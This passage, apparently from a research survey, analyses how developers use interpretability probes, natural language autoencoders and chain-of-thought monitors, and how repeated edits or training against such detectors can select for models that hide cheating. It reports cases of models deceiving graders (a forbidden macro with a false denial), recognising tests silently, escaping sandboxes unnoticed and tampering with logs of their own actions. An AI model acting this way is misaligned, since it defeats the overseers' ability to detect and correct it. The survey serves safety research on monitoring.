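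An edit based on a diagnosis is an example of the third response. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) suggests another example, in which a language model describes the misbehaviour a monitor catches, in both specific and general terms, and developers train the model on principles drawn from those descriptions. The post predicts that this would hide less misbehaviour than a simple penalty, but it reports no measurements. Developers who make repeated edits move to the second response once they stop asking why an edit failed and just keep the one that passes.

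The spectrum ranks responses by how directly they use the detector, but the number of attempts matters too. Choosing between two models once is probably less risky than a thousand rounds of diagnosis and repair.

### Measuring the pressure

The KL divergence, which earlier measured how far training had moved a chatbot's answers, can also measure selection between edited models. Suppose developers make *n* edited versions of the coding model in the same way and keep the one with the lowest probe score. Let *u* be the share of all possible versions that score worse than a given one. For a version made at random, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, its probability density is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence between the two distributions is the average of ln(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) over the best of *n*. Since ln *u* then averages −1/*n*, the result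 is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The formula assumes that no two versions tie. Keeping the best of 2 versions gives 0.19 nats, the best of 10 gives 1.40, the best of 16 gives 1.84 and the best of 1,000 gives 5.91. Selection pressure therefore grows slowly with the number of versions and doesn't begin at any particular number.

Nats measure how strongly the probe's score influenced the choice, but not whether the choice favoured honest models or ones that hide their cheating. If 2% of edits hide the cheating, there is a 28% chance that at least one of 16 does, so the chance of choosing such an edit is at most 28%. It could be much lower if edits that remove the cheating score equally well.

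The number of edits can be a misleading measure of selection pressure, because developers can optimise even a single edit against a probe. Developers who make ten edits by hand and keep the best apply 1.40 nats of pressure. If an algorithm instead adjusts one edit to make the edited model's probe score as low as possible, and the result beats all but one in a million of the edits it could have made, the selection amounts to ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The algorithm doesn't have to try a million edits, because it can use the gradient through the probe to change every number in the edit at once.

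An algorithm can fit an edit without this problem. The learned steering methods in the last section used examples of the desired behaviour, so they put selection pressure on behaviour and not on the detector.

### How much pressure a proxy can withstand

The standard early evidence comes from reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers to score well on these imitations, using reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* selection. With both methods, the answers' scores on the gold model eventually fell as optimisation continued.

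Reinforcement learning had to move the answers further, in nats, than best-of-*n* did to improve or worsen them by the same amount. A limit in nats that is safe for one method may therefore be wrong for another. The imitation's score was related to the gold score in a similar way under both methods, which suggests that developers should also track how much the imitation's score has changed.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in DPO and similar methods, even though they have no separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods:

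*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here *R* is the true quality of the answers, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. Quality is highest when ln *d* = α/β − 1, which is a KL divergence of

e^(2(α/β − 1))

The peak comes at 7.4 nats if α is twice β and at 55 nats if α is three times β. How much optimisation a proxy can withstand therefore depends heavily on the proxy.

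More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the judgements of a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Performance grew roughly in proportion to

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Once *K* is larger than ln *M*, further optimisation achieves little. A thousand comparisons give ln *M* = 6.9 and a million give 13.8, so a thousand times more data only doubles the useful amount of optimisation. The law leaves out constant factors, which means that these figures are not safe limits.

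All three papers studied the selection of answers. Selecting edited models with a probe is mathematically similar, but the constants could be very different, and nobody seems to have measured them.

### Discarding every model that fails

Developers can set a threshold and stop at the first model that passes, rather than keep the model with the lowest score. Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) that this approach differs from training in kind as well as degree.

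In his example, developers have a list of training ideas, and 10% of the ideas produce an aligned model. Their detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model needs only a small change to its weights to pass. If the developers train against the detector, the misaligned models will probably learn to pass, and only about 10% of the passing models will be aligned. If they instead discard each model that fails and try another idea, each idea has a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) of producing an aligned model that passes and a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of producing a misaligned one that passes, so half of the passing models are aligned.

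MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence will find a French speaker, but if they announce the sentence on a poster, they will find a person who has looked up the translation.

The result depends on how well the detector separates aligned from misaligned models and on what fraction of the ideas work. If 1% of the ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

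#### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to edits. The rates in this example are assumptions chosen for illustration. The developers start each edit from a fresh copy of the coding model. An edit removes the cheating with probability 0.20 and hides it from the probe with probability 0.02. Otherwise, with probability 0.78, the probe still flags the model and the developers try again. The chance of ending with hidden cheating after at most *n* tries is

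0.02 × (1 + 0.78 + 0.78² + … + 0.78ⁿ⁻¹) = 0.02 × (1 − 0.78ⁿ) / 0.22

| Maximum number of tries | Cheating removed | Cheating hidden | Still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| 5 | 65% | 6.5% | 29% |
| 10 | 83% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| No limit | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% |

With ten tries instead of one, the developers are about four times as likely to end up with hidden cheating, but also about four times as likely to remove it. On every try, a model that passes has the same 9.1% chance of hiding its cheating (0.02/0.22). Because 22% of edits pass, stopping at the first pass also limits the selection pressure to ln(1/0.22), or 1.5 nats, however many edits the developers try. The pressure has no such limit if they instead keep the edit with the lowest score.

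#### When the method may not work

This reassuring result depends on knowing that each edit has a 20% chance of success. A commenter on MacDermott's post objected that attempts are likely to be correlated, because alignment may be easy enough that many ideas work or so hard that almost none do. MacDermott agreed that starting again helps only if some but not all of the ideas work. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* (2025), a reply to his post, adds that each failure should lower the developers' estimate of how good their ideas are.

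Edits to one model are probably more correlated than separate training runs, because developers use the same tool and often the same direction. If the direction is only a by-product of cheating, every edit based on it will fail.

Suppose there is an even chance that the method cannot remove the cheating at all. In that case each edit hides the cheating with probability 0.02 and otherwise leaves it flagged. The chance that a model passing on try *k* is hiding its cheating is now

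0.02 × (0.78ᵏ⁻¹ + 0.98ᵏ⁻¹) / (0.22 × 0.78ᵏ⁻¹ + 0.02 × 0.98ᵏ⁻¹)

The chance that a passing edit has only hidden the cheating is 0.04/0.24, or 17%, on the first try and 47% on the tenth. The tenth edit is no worse than the first, but nine failures have raised the chance that the method doesn't work from 50% to 89%, and a method that doesn't work can pass only by hiding the cheating. A passing probe result looks the same on either try, so developers who see only the final report will miss the increased risk unless they also know how many attempts came before it.

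From the eleventh try on, a model that passes is more likely to be hiding its cheating than to have stopped. This threshold depends on the assumed rates, as the table shows.

| Change to the assumptions | First try on which a pass more likely means hidden cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 11th |
| An edit hides the cheating with probability 0.10 | 2nd |
| An edit hides the cheating with probability 0.002 | 22nd |
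| The chance that the method cannot work is 10% | 21st |
| The method certainly can work | Never |

The number of safe edits therefore varies from case to case. In this example, making the probe ten times harder to fool only doubles the number of tries, because repeated failures are strong evidence against the method.

Some researchers hope that hiding will be very rare with better tools. One participant in the discussion of Hubinger's post argued that a tool would be hard to fool if it read a model's computation in small enough steps, because each step would be too simple to disguise anything. A single probe at one layer provides nowhere near that much detail.

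More pressure on a proxy can also be worthwhile. The reply to MacDermott uses Bayes' rule in the form

odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned) × odds of alignment before the test

When a model passes MacDermott's detector, the odds that it is aligned rise ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. Suppose training against the detector made it useless but also raised the original odds to 2:1, perhaps by shaping the model's values early. Two thirds of the passing models would then be aligned, even though the detector had contributed nothing to the final check. The same could be true of an edit that uses the detector heavily. The developers would need separate evidence that the odds had improved, since the detector could no longer provide it.

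### Choosing each edit from the last reading

The reply also argues that developers should use failures to learn which ideas to abandon, instead of drawing again from the same list. Most people would sensibly do this after nine failed edits, but each new edit then depends on the detector's earlier readings. MacDermott acknowledges that real developers often use earlier validation scores to decide what to try next and can overfit to those scores.

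Statisticians have studied a similar problem with holdout sets, which are data analysts set aside to check their conclusions. The usual guarantees assume that the analyst chose a hypothesis without seeing those data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) examines what happens when analysts reuse a holdout set and let each result guide the next question. It cites Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst picks the variables that seem related to an outcome and then tests them on the same data. The chosen variables can look highly significant even if all the data are random noise.

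Selection pressure can be much stronger when each edit builds on the best one so far. Suppose an edit has 20 settings, each with two options. None of the settings affects cheating, but because of flaws in the probe, one option in each lowers the probe's score by 0.1 and the other raises it by 0.1. Developers who try 21 random combinations and keep the best will lower the score by about 0.8 on average. Developers who start with one combination, change one setting at a time and keep each change that helps will lower it by the full 2.0, also with 21 readings.

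The random search applies 2.1 nats of selection pressure by the best-of-*n* formula. The step-by-step search finds the best of 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, which amounts to 13.9 nats. Each change looks harmless, and the developers may believe they are steadily removing the problem.

In the worked example, suppose that following the probe's score raises the chance of hiding the cheating by two percentage points with each try, from 2% on the first to 20% on the tenth, while the chance of removing it stays at 20%. With at most ten tries, the chance of ending with hidden cheating is then 24% instead of 8.3%. These rates are assumptions too, and a good diagnosis after each failure could instead make removal more likely. The danger is greatest when the developers learn how to lower the score without learning what causes the cheating.

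#### Reporting less

One remedy is to tell the developers less about the detector's results. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes guarantees based on how much information the analyst's results contain about the data. If the detector reports only pass or fail and the developers stop at the first pass, they know only that every earlier edit failed when they make a new one. A fixed plan for responding to failures can then produce at most ten different edits in ten tries. If each edit has a 2% chance of hiding the cheating, the chance that at least one of them does is at most 20%.

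If the probe instead reports a score to three decimal places, there are about 1,000 possible readings after the first edit. The plan could then lead to 1,000 different second edits and a million different third edits, some of which are likely to fool the probe. Multiplying the number of possible edits by 2% no longer gives a useful limit.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) applies this approach to scientific data, using a holdout that returns only yes or no. An earlier method, the reusable holdout, also returns estimates of statistical significance. The number of false hypotheses it can safely handle grows with the square of the holdout set's size.

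These guarantees protect against overfitting to chance features of a particular sample. They would help if the developers had overfitted to the 500 coding tasks they used to test the model, as would testing on new tasks. But neither would help if the probe consistently misses a certain kind of cheating, because it would miss that cheating on new tasks too. The statistical theory's limit on repeated edits is therefore probably too high.

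A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares selection pressure to a limited supply of gas for keeping a pot warm. Developers can use a set of alignment metrics to keep a model aligned for a while, but if they select too hard, the model drifts in ways that the metrics miss. According to the post, the resemblance to heat is probably a coincidence. The comparison still fits the step-by-step search well, because each reading that guides an edit makes the next reading less informative.

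### Damage from many edits

The worked example started every edit from a fresh copy. Developers can avoid repeating earlier work by editing the same model again, but the side effects can add up. The evidence for this comes from knowledge editing, where researchers make small changes to a model to update individual facts. These edits don't target goals, so they show only how well a model withstands repeated changes.

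*SAKE* (2025) tested editing methods on models that process audio and found that two of them, MEND and KE, usually deteriorated after only a few further edits. The models often failed to retain the earlier changes, although most methods left unrelated knowledge largely intact.

*Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) is closer to the running example because it studies code. Researchers repeatedly edited coding models to reflect changes in programming interfaces. With four common methods, including ROME and MEMIT, the edited models solved none of the test problems in most settings, even with five attempts at each. One model repeatedly wrote "def", the Python keyword that begins a function. Models edited with GRACE, the most robust method, still solved 52–58% of the problems. GRACE stores its edits separately and leaves the original weights unchanged.

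Newer methods allow many more edits before the model degrades. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which edited medical knowledge, AlphaEdit preserved most general abilities after 100 edits, while Llama models edited with MEMIT produced random punctuation. *ManiEdit* (2026) made 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using long passages of text. Two older methods reduced the model's accuracy on three language tasks to nearly zero after 100 edits, and a third, MOSE, did the same by 500 edits. The paper's new method kept accuracy within 1–2% of the original throughout.

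*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), which introduced MOSE, had reported that the method largely preserved the abilities of Llama 3 8B. That test used short facts, which may be easier to insert than long passages. The number of edits a model can take before its abilities degrade therefore depends on the edits and the model as well as the method.

The largest experiments involve thousands of edits. *HiEdit* (2026) found that models' general abilities fell sharply after 5,000 edits with most of the existing methods it tested, while its new method kept most abilities close to their original level after 10,000. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) followed models through 10,000 edits and found that their language ability declined as the edited weights grew. Methods that calculated each update to give the same result as making all the edits at once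 kept the weights relatively stable and preserved that ability.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail why repeated edits degrade a model. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than others, and a model's general abilities depend heavily on the directions it stretches most. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions. When the researchers protected them, models kept much more of their general ability over as many as 20,000 edits.

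Ten edits with a good recent method are therefore unlikely to ruin the coding model, but ten with an older one might. Damage could also make the probe's score misleading. A model that can only repeat "def" may get a low score because it no longer does anything the probe would detect as cheating. Milder damage could still move the activations outside the range on which researchers fitted the probe. Starting each edit from the original model prevents damage from accumulating, but the developers are still selecting a model that passes the probe.

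### Edits until a detector fails

The knowledge-editing experiments measure how many edits a model can take before it loses its abilities. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how many edits it takes before a detector stops working. In the closest experiment, Fel and colleagues trained a toy network and found that linear probes could no longer detect a forbidden feature when they removed its direction at least once every ten updates. But they varied the time between removals during training, so their result can't be converted into a number of edits.

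Researchers would need thousands of attempts to fix the model, and an independent way to count cheating, to learn whether a pass on the tenth edit is less trustworthy than a pass on the first. If the rates assumed in the worked example were correct and the method could work, about 107 of every 1,000 attempts would reach a tenth edit. About 24 of those would pass, and only about two of the 24 would be hiding the cheating. An automated experiment on a small model could probably run enough attempts, but the rates it measured might not apply to a larger model or a different probe.

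## How AI developers use internal signals in practice

The developers of released models also find problems, change something and check again, but outsiders see only what they publish, which is mostly findings. Anthropic has described in some detail how it reads activations, and OpenAI has done the same for chains of thought.

### Turning activations into text

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that translates activations into readable text. Unlike a probe, which detects only what researchers chose in advance, an NLA doesn't need a preset target, so it can reveal things they didn't think to look for.

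Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build the tool from two modified copies of the model. The first copy, the verbaliser, takes a vector of activations *h* and writes an explanation *z*. The second, the reconstructor, reads only *z* and tries to recover *h*. Training reduces the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

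where *ĥ*(*z*) is the reconstruction. The researchers measure success by comparing this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. Their tools removed 60–80% of that error.

This objective doesn't require the explanations to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code that reconstructs activations perfectly but that humans can't understand. In some early runs, the explanations did collapse into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries written by another Claude model. They then tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the plain meaning of the words. The researchers still expect that enough optimisation would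 eventually produce a code, so training pressure can make an interpretability tool's output unreadable.

The explanations also contain many false details. For example, the tool described a text about Korean historical records by naming a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred across neighbouring words. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking this way.

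### Tests the model recognised without saying so

The audit's main finding was about evaluation awareness. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the activations at 50 random points in the model's response and had another model grade the explanation of each. If any explanation showed awareness of a test, the transcript counted as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

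By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. On real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, awareness was below 1%.

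These percentages are useful mainly for comparing one test with another. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, the any-of-50 rule would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. The rule can also miss awareness. On a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the tool detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it, because 50 points from a response of several thousand words usually missed the relevant passage.

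Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised measured awareness on all six evaluations, and steering it away lowered measured awareness. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about an unknown compound into a message from a chemist who had just made it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise.

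A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so, which weakens one of the main checks on an edit. If the coding model cheats less after an edit, the developers will want to know that it also cheats less when it doesn't suspect a test. The steering test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 addressed this by suppressing the suspicion. Developers can also change the test itself by rewriting the prompts. The model can't learn to hide anything from this, because its weights stay the same. But if developers rewrote each prompt until the tool detected no awareness, they could end up selecting prompts on which the tool fails, just as training against the tool can select for a model on which it fails.

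### From a finding to its cause

One case in the audit covers most of the cycle of finding, fixing and rechecking a problem. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it.

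The model seemed fixated on the user's supposed native language, so the researchers suspected the cause was training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response. They searched the training data and found such examples.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report repairing the data, retraining the model or taking a second reading with the NLA. Their approach is still a relatively safe way to use an internal signal, because they used the NLA to decide where to look and then confirmed the explanation from the data. After a repair, they could count how often the model answered in the wrong language, without relying on the NLA again. In the previous section's spectrum of responses, this approach is a diagnosis followed by a change to the cause.

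Deception is harder to handle this way because outside observers often can't count how many times it succeeds. In a second case from the audit, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations referred to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. They confirmed part of this with attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features contribute to an output. The model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that more than on the calculator. A developer who treated every mention of deception as a lie would have penalised this response, even though the researchers concluded that the model hadn't planned to deceive.

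The case closest to the running example comes from the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Its written reasoning did not explain the line, but the NLA's explanations described it as a trick to mislead a grader. This gave Anthropic's developers an internal signal that the model was cheating. The research paper describes no change to training in response.

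Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the NLA to make single edits. In one experiment, the instructions to Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's explanation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions, Δ, gave them a direction for steering:

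*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. They applied it at a single token, and the model gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered in a random direction. Since the edit was written in words, it comes close to Wentworth's idea of describing a target in the model's internal language. It changed what the model believed about the reward, though, and left its interest in reward alone. The original behaviour was also fragile. It depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

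### Monitors in production

By December 2026, Anthropic was using related tools outside audits. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team had moved from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

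One reason for the shift is that models increasingly think without writing their thoughts down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents, including some in which its models attacked outside computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was thinking when it acted.

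The team wants to use interpretability to catch misbehaviour during training as well as after release. A monitor used during training stays independent only if staff respond to a flag by looking for its cause, as they did with the language switching, rather than restarting training until the flags stop.

NLAs require so much compute that developers have so far not used them directly as a training reward. An NLA generates around 500 tokens for each activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. The company is trying to reduce the compute NLAs need, which would also make them easier to use as a reward.

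### Accidental training on the chain of thought

OpenAI aims not to grade a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, for the reasons Baker and colleagues' experiments suggest. It later discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5.

OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read the models' reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy and began improving its internal processes to keep the mistake from recurring. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer is mostly reassured and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

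This is the nearest thing to a field test of training against a monitor, and the result fits the earlier experiments, in which a small amount of pressure often did little harm. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure would make chains of thought harder to monitor. The incident also shows how easily a developer with a clear rule against training on a held-out signal can break that rule, just by giving a grader the whole transcript instead of the final answer.

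### Whether visible reasoning is still a usable check

Developers who edit a model could avoid training on its chain of thought and use the chain of thought as an independent check. Recent evidence suggests that this check is getting weaker even when nobody trains against the chain of thought.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, warned of this in May 2026. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts at AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations, and concluded that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. In December, AISI published results from its own tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues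 (2026) write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Deleting a failing test or copying an expected answer takes much less thought than solving these problems, so a coding model with this ability could cheat without writing any plan in its reasoning.

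AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test measures how well models can omit content when told to, and does not show how often they hide things unprompted.

In a third experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That percentage excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and it refused in 64% of all runs. If the refusal rate was the same in every sandbox, about 16% of runs in the weakest one ended in an undetected escape. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated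 actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Models also react to being monitored. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they had information about a monitor. During a test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

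#### Why the reasoning becomes less informative

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes in OpenAI's models by measuring how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models became better at reasoning without writing as they got better at predicting text in pretraining, and with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over their written reasoning.

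An earlier study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, was more encouraging. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled its reasoning as instructed only 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for its final answers, and more reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their reasoning. The newer result suggests the opposite about reinforcement learning, perhaps because the training methods or the models differ. A safeguard that relies on models lacking this ability may therefore not work for the next model.

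Both of Wang and colleagues' measurements are indirect. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some of their tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. The researchers nonetheless expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. Инк also describes a commercial pressure toward models that are harder to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but the long reasoning takes more time and computing power.

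Better pretraining is making the chain of thought less informative without rewarding models for obfuscation, so a rule against training on the chain of thought cannot fully preserve the information in it. A single edit has the same limitation, because even if it leaves the chain of thought exactly as informative as before, that may not be very informative.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) spends more than 25 pages on monitorability, with separate tests for models that are trying to evade a monitor and models that are not. The standard tests show that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models did. It still clearly revealed some serious cases, such as attempts by OpenAI's agents to tamper with records of their own actions. The outside evaluator METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully altered the reasoning itself. OpenAI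 has largely kept monitoring of this reasoning out of training, but *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, argues that the company has no promising backup for when such monitoring fails, because it does not use other techniques that look inside the model, although it is increasing its investment in alternatives.

### What the public record leaves out

The companies decide which cases to publish. They sometimes release embarrassing ones, including the accidental grading, but a case with a clear cause is easier to write up than one that staff patched without understanding it. Readers therefore can't tell from the published cases what share of internal findings lead to changes in training, or what share of those changes work.

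To learn how a fix affected a detector, researchers would need a second model trained the same way except for the fix. Developers rarely have a reason to pay for one at full scale, and outsiders have no access to one. Without this comparison, if a new model triggers fewer alarms than its predecessor, the drop could come from the fix, any of the other changes between the two models, or the detector getting worse.

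The most serious gap is that a trait that escaped every detector would leave no record. Anthropic has some evidence of how often this might happen, from a test in which it planted the trait itself. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed reward models favour, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this motive. AI agents then investigated the model. They discovered the motive in 12–15% of attempts when they had an NLA but no access to the training data, compared with less than 3% when they had other interpretability tools but no NLA.

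That is a real improvement, but it means that at least 85% of the investigations failed to find a motive that was certainly there. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their model has such a motive, and their audit would find it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is still

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%

A human team working for weeks on a real audit would probably do better than one automated investigation. The tool also has to read the right part of the network. NLAs that read a later layer of the same model often mentioned the individual habits but did not mention reward models.

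### Whether to keep interpretability out of training

If chains of thought are becoming less useful, developers have more reason to read activations and to train on what they read. Goodfire openly does such training, and has used probes to reward a model for correcting its false claims. Critics of the company want to keep interpretability as an independent test for a time when a model's behaviour and written reasoning look fine and only its activations are left to check.

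Tom McGrath of Goodfire proposes that developers train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another, much as data analysts keep a holdout set. The experiments by Jiang and colleagues and by Wong and colleagues give this proposal some support, since in both a probe kept out of training still worked after the model had learned to evade a different detector.

The critics' best reply is that two tools may miss the same cheats. Suppose the training tool and the test tool each miss 10% of cheats. If training removes every cheat the first tool can see, the second tool's usefulness depends on how many of the remaining cheats it catches, not on its average accuracy. It will still miss only 10% of them if its mistakes are unrelated to the first tool's, but it might miss half if the two tools tend to fail on the same cheats. Wong and colleagues' language-model judges had shared weaknesses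 of this kind. McGrath's proposal therefore needs evidence that the tools fail in different ways, which developers can't get just by giving them different names or fitting them on different data.

Neel Nanda considers the danger of training on internals an empirical question, and he doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as that independent test. The auditing results support his doubt. A test that misses a planted motive most of the time is a poor final safeguard, and Anthropic's own team doesn't treat its tools as one. If developers refused to study training on internals, they also wouldn't learn when it is safe.

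Critics can accept all of this and still object to using the method on the most capable models. A test that is weak now can improve, and the NLA audit found things that neither behaviour nor written reasoning had revealed. Experiments on small models may reveal little about a large model that recognises when it is being tested. The two positions are compatible in practice, because researchers could train against probes in small models, as Nanda wants, while developers keep some tools out of the training of models they release.

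Others in the debate think the risk depends on how shallow the probed feature is. A model can easily drop a surface feature and keep cheating, as Jiang and colleagues' model did when it stopped writing comments in its code. If the feature is part of how the model decides to cheat, removing it should also stop the cheating.

A feature's depth is hard to establish in advance, however, and can't be inferred from a probe's accuracy. Developers could test it by making a single edit to the feature in a copy of the model and checking whether the copy cheats less. Even a feature that passes may shift during training, since the scores of Wong and colleagues' best-matched probe drifted while it was suppressing cheating.
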